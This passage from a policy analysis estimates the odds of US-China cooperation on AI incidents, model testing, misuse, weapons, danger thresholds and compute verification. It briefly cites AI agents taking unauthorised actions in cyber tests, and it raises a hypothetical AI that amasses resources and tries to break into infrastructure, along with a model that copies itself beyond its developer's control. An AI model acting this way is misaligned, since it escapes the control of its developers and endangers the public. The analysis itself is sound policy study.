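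One recommendation is to limit the standards talks to ordinary product safety, such as reliability and adversarial testing. The record on 5G supports this, because companies that want to sell everywhere have a reason to agree. Agreement would become less likely if American export rules again made engineers afraid to speak in meetings, or if China took its proposals to the ITU or WAICO instead.

### The incident channel: built, used, and used in time

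The channel's value depends on whether the two governments build it, whether either uses it for a real incident, and whether the warning arrives before the other side finds out on its own.

Washington and Beijing have a good record of setting up direct lines. RSIS (2023) lists three earlier ones: the presidents' hotline (which followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96), the defence ministries' line, and one for space. Both governments have also announced the AI channel in writing. But their first AI dialogue lapsed for 28 months after one meeting, and neither has said who will staff the new line. The estimated chance that they will set it up is 75 per cent.

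Chinese officials have answered some American crisis calls and not others, which bears on whether they would use a hotline for AI incidents. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls went unanswered in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after American and Chinese military planes collided near Hainan. China also refused a call in 2023 over the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, but its top general took Mark Milley's calls in 2020 and 2021. Two of these five well-known attempts therefore succeeded. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that most crisis communications are classified, so there may have been others.

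Chinese officials have not always volunteered bad news about disease outbreaks. They reported H7N9 bird flu promptly, but SARS only after rumours had spread and Covid-19 only after the WHO asked. Rivals can do better. The American and Soviet governments used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

There will be incidents to report. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). But either government might choose not to report such an event to its rival. Given the mixed record, 50 per cent is a fair estimate of the chance of a report if the channel exists. Multiplying by the estimated 75 per cent chance that the channel is built gives about 38 per cent overall.

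A timely warning is even less likely. Of the three outbreaks, H7N9 was the only one in which China gave a warning before outsiders knew something was wrong. Applying that one-in-three rate brings the overall probability to about 13 per cent.

Warnings could be slower than disease reports, because a company would have to tell its government about an accident before officials began deciding what to reveal. The defence ministries' line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Logogram. Lawfare describes a hypothetical AI system that amasses resources on stock markets while trying to get into critical infrastructure, which might leave the two governments only minutes to act. But announcing an AI incident would not close a city or stop travel, so local officials would have less to fear. American officials might be no quicker than Chinese ones, because they would be revealing what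 their newest models can do.

Several changes would raise the odds:

- a short list of events that always require a report, as for new human influenza, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control
- a legal duty on companies to tell their own government within hours
- engineers on call at both ends, and routine messages so that an alert is not the first one anyone has sent

With these in place, the chance of use might rise to 70 per cent and the chance of a timely warning to 50 per cent. The overall chance would then be about 26 per cent, double the original estimate.

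Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends standing talks modelled on the two militaries' regular meetings about safety at sea, arguing that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. This is sensible, but China still cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022. The AI channel would be safer if technical agencies ran it rather than the Treasury or the military. Washington could also ruin it by using a Chinese alert to justify new export controls, because Beijing would then have little reason to send another.

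### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent expects the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release. Cooperation on this would require a meeting with specialists present, which has perhaps a 75 per cent chance of happening by 2028, and then an exchange of methods, which has perhaps an 80 per cent chance if they meet. The chance of both is about 60 per cent.

How useful the exchange would be depends on what the specialists share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged four areas of research by four dangers. Cooperation could speed up AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They concluded that two areas were relatively safe:

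- Verification research, which develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre. It mostly confirms what a developer already knows, so it is unlikely to make models more capable.
- Protocols, or written procedures such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident. They record what both sides already know.

The riskier areas were shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, and methods of evaluating models. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step" helped testers, and some developers have since built it into their models. Testing a model's hacking ability may also require details of the networks it would attack.

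These are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of each area. Their distinction still helps to interpret Bessent's plan. The 60 per cent refers to protocols, meaning written descriptions of how a government organises testing. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the two governments will share with each other the actual tests they use for biological or cyber dangers.

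Even friendly companies find it hard to agree to test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude the deal, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues for direct channels between American and Chinese companies and researchers. These would involve fewer officials but meet the same commercial suspicion. An exchange would also be lopsided, because Americans can download and study many Chinese models, while the leading American models are closed.

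Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that Beijing sees tests built around closed American models as a way to protect American companies, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside checks. Dong argues that the two countries should develop verification first and let trust follow, and proposes tests that third parties can repeat. A scholar at a leading state university can evidently argue for outside checks in public, though that does not make them government policy.

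### Criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants a terrorist group to get AI help with a biological weapon, and both have spoken of acting together. In May, Bessent announced plans for a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, the Chinese side reported a promise to prevent misuse jointly, but the American side did not. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries' documents stress protecting model weights from theft, and suggested that the official dialogue include a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors.

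Open weights are the main obstacle to cooperation on criminal misuse. Criminals can download open models too, so a strict promise to prevent misuse would require Chinese companies to give up open release, one of their main advantages abroad. The US and Chinese governments also define misuse differently. For example, China tried to have the UN cybercrime treaty cover false information. China also suspended cooperation with the United States on crime in August 2022.

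A shared interest and two separate announcements would suggest a chance of about 60 per cent, but these obstacles reduce it to about 40. A serious attack in China by someone using a Chinese open-weight model would raise the chance sharply.

### Human control of weapons

The nuclear promise made in Lima will probably stand, because neither government wants to do what it forbids. Extending it to other weapons is harder. The two governments have had five recent chances to endorse the same words on military AI. They did so in The Hague in 2023 and Lima in 2024, but not in Seoul in 2024, A Coruña in February 2026 or Shenzhen last month, where only Bessent announced an understanding. Going by that record, the chance of extending the promise is 40 per cent, but a new text would have to restrain the governments more than Lima did, so 30 per cent is more realistic.

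The odds would rise if China published its own version of the Shenzhen understanding, perhaps after the leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. They would fall if either military came to depend on weapons that choose their own targets, for example in planning for a war over Taiwan. Even a published promise would be almost impossible to check, because a software update can switch a weapon from human to automatic control.

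### Danger thresholds

A threshold sets in advance the point at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. Chinese and Western scientists have unofficially agreed on "red lines", and Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish its own. But China's government declined to sign the Seoul ministerial statement, and Trump has resisted new guardrails. If each government has a one-in-three chance of agreeing to thresholds by 2028, and they decide independently, the chance that both agree is about 11 per cent. In practice their decisions are linked. An accident might persuade both at once, but neither would want to move alone.

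A threshold based on what models can do would be easier to agree on than one based on computing power, because the country with fewer chips would have less reason to object. But someone would have to test for those abilities, which again raises the problem of who gets access to unreleased models.

### How to check a limit on training

If governments agreed to cap the number of calculations used to train any model, a developer would need a large number of chips to break the limit quickly. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which companies had to report to the government. A leading chip from 2023 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

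Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and can sometimes detect the heat.

| Check | What it shows | How a cheat could avoid it | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are, and their rough size | Spread the work over many ordinary-looking sites | Yes |
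| Electricity and heat | Whether a site is busy | Claim that the chips are doing permitted work | Partly: meter readings need access |
| Chip production and sales | How many chips a country could have | Smuggle chips, make them secretly or rent them abroad | Partly |
| Inspections of data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | Keep some sites undeclared | No |
| Records kept by the chips | What kind of computation ran, and for how long | Tamper with the chips or the records | No |

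A rise in CFC-11 emissions is suspicious in itself, but heat from a data centre could come just as well from answering customers' questions as from training a forbidden model on the same chips. Outsiders could therefore find the places to inspect but couldn't show that anyone had broken the rule, much as satellites can find China's missile silos but can't count the warheads in them.

Checks inside the data centre are less developed. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods of verifying computing use are still in their infancy and would have to resist tampering or have a back-up, such as spot checks of chip shipments. Inspectors might also learn about a site's security systems and weaknesses. Each government could fear that the other had hidden a way to fake compliance in a shared tool, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws.

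Chips are a fair equivalent of naval tonnage for large AI training runs, though a poor one for small runs and for copying another company's model. R Street finds no equivalent of tonnage in AI, but it is right that counting a model's parameters in a way that matches its abilities is nearly impossible. A limit on chips would also have to fall over time, as better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

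The estimate of 2 per cent comes from multiplying three rough probabilities. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that both governments want a common limit before 2029. If they do, there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that they agree on the level and on what China gets in return, most likely chips. If they agree, there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that both admit inspectors, which the United States has done for nuclear weapons and China never has. The result is 1.6 per cent, rounded to 2.

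Joint research on verification could start much sooner, since it restricts nobody. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. The experiment helped advance arms control while the two governments were still rivals.

### What being behind does to China's interest in limits

China's best models are some months behind the American ones. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. His explanation is plausible but self-serving, since it implies that the United States should keep racing.

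Which country benefits from a limit depends on the kind of limit. If the two governments set a fixed ceiling at today's American level, it would bind American companies at once and Chinese ones only when they caught up. That would close the gap, which should suit China. A one-year pause by both countries should suit the United States because the gap would stay. Limiting American companies would also leave Chinese companies with fewer new models to copy.

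China refused even to discuss a nuclear ceiling well above its own arsenal, so it may also have little interest in a ceiling on AI. It would again worry about being kept in second place and about what inspectors would see. Chinese AI companies don't want to stop either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

A smaller gap might therefore help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But equality would also improve China's alternatives to an agreement, so under Kastner and colleagues' bargaining theory China would ask for more. American companies also worry about losing their lead. When Anthropic's chief executive announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer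 from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### Where rivalry will dominate

Chips are the clearest example of a subject kept separate from AI talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls out of the September talks. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Keeping chips separate makes small agreements easier, but it also removes the concession China would most likely demand for a large one.

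**Leadership in models** matters to both governments as a source of wealth and military power. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". She and the other analysts interviewed thought modest steps were more likely.

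**Military uses** will stay largely outside any agreement, because the armed forces that would have to follow the rules keep their systems secret. China is least likely to compromise on **control of information**, but cooperation on accidents is still possible if negotiators define "AI safety" to exclude speech.

**Influence in developing countries** is a more open contest. China offers cheap models, training and membership of WAICO, while American companies offer stronger models, usually at a higher price. Competition could improve safety if customers demanded evidence from both countries' companies that their models were safe. It could also push companies to release models before testing them properly, which a government with few engineers of its own would struggle to notice.
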